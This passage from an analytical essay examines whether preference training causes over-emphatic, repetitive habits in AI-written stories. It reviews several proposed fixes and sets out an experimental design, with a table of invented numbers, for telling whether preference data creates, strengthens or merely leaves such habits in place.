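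Other changes to preference training have the same limitation. *Diverse Preference Optimization* trains the model on pairs in which a rare, good answer is preferred to a common, poor one. This made stories 74.6% more diverse, and they won about as many comparisons as before. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) builds creativity into preference training and reports more novel and surprising writing than GPT-4o's. Rewarding surprise could even make constant highlighting worse, since lines written to stand out are often surprising.

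Stories can also score as more varied on the usual measures while keeping some of the same habits. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories still converged on similar emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences that are only implicit in the data. If so, developers might need to identify a preference, such as one for ending on a maxim, before they could remove its effect.

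### Less predictable, but better?

Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) reviews a model from a new lab that blames training for the sameness of AI prose. One of the reviewer's complaints about AI writing in general is the short sentence at the end of a paragraph that only tells readers that what they have just read "matters". The reviewer found the new model's writing less predictable but not necessarily better.

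This is one reviewer's judgement, but it makes sense. A model trained to be less predictable might replace a predictable closing line about the scarf with an unexpected one about the kettle that the story supports no better. The lab's diagnosis is also too broad to identify preference-based fine-tuning as the cause, because SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards are forms of training too.

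Platformer reports that the company Every has approached the problem by building a copy-editing agent from 30,000 past edits by its editor in chief. Like Chakrabarty and colleagues' method, this uses an expert's corrections as the standard, which shows a model what to write instead as well as what to avoid.

*Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026), a blog post, offers an explanation that doesn't involve preferences. It found that models trained with supervised fine-tuning failed to match the mix of text in their own training data. An additional training step brought the output closer to that mix, improving one measure of the difference by 49%. The post also reports that creativity scores rose by 164% and that the model no longer overused phrases typical of AI writing.

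If the SFT began from a base model that had seen little text by other models, this would be good evidence that overused phrases can arise without preference training, but if it began from a finished chatbot, the phrases could be left over from earlier preference training. The figures are the author's own. Also, matching the overall frequency of a phrase doesn't ensure that it appears where the context justifies it.

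### From remedy to cause

Suppose a developer changes the preference data so that judges favour restraint, and the number of stories dominated by the scarf falls from 40 in 100 to 10. This fall alone wouldn't show that the old preference data had caused the habit, because it could happen in at least three situations, shown here with invented numbers.

| What the usual preference training does | After SFT | After usual preference data | After restrained preference data |
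|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the habit | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| Strengthens it | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Leaves it in place | 40 | 40 | 10 |

Someone who sees only the last two columns can't tell the rows apart. The odds formula leads to the same conclusion. If 94% of a model's stories are emphatic, and judges then prefer the plain version 62% of the time, further training at a β of 0.1 should reduce the emphatic share to about 10%. The calculation is the same whether the 94% came from earlier preference training, SFT examples or advertising slogans. If the further training works, it shows that preference training can control the habit, which is useful to a developer but doesn't establish where the habit began.

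But if only the judgements change, while the starting model, algorithm, β and prompts stay the same, the judgements must account for the difference between 40 and 10. Over-emphasis then can't be an unavoidable result of writing one token at a time or of over-reading prompts, because both models do those things. The algorithm alone can't explain it either. The usual judgements must at least have failed to remove over-emphasis that other judgements would have removed, which makes them a cause in the weak sense.

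Two additions to the experiment would narrow the possibilities further. Counting the scarf stories after SFT would fill in the first column and show which row applies. A third version of the model could learn from pairs in which both answers are equally emphatic, so that the judgements neither reward nor punish emphasis. If this version's count stayed at the SFT level while training on the usual pairs raised the count, the usual judgements would have caused the increase.

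Baldo and colleagues come closest to this design for over-emphasis. Their experiment with penalties for listed faults changed only the reward, but the starting model had already been through post-training. Chung and colleagues' comparison is also well controlled, but it measured variety rather than over-emphasis.

A failed remedy would also be hard to interpret. If restrained preference data left the count at 40, the habit might have a cause that preference training can't easily change, or the judges might have seen too few restrained stories to test the remedy properly.
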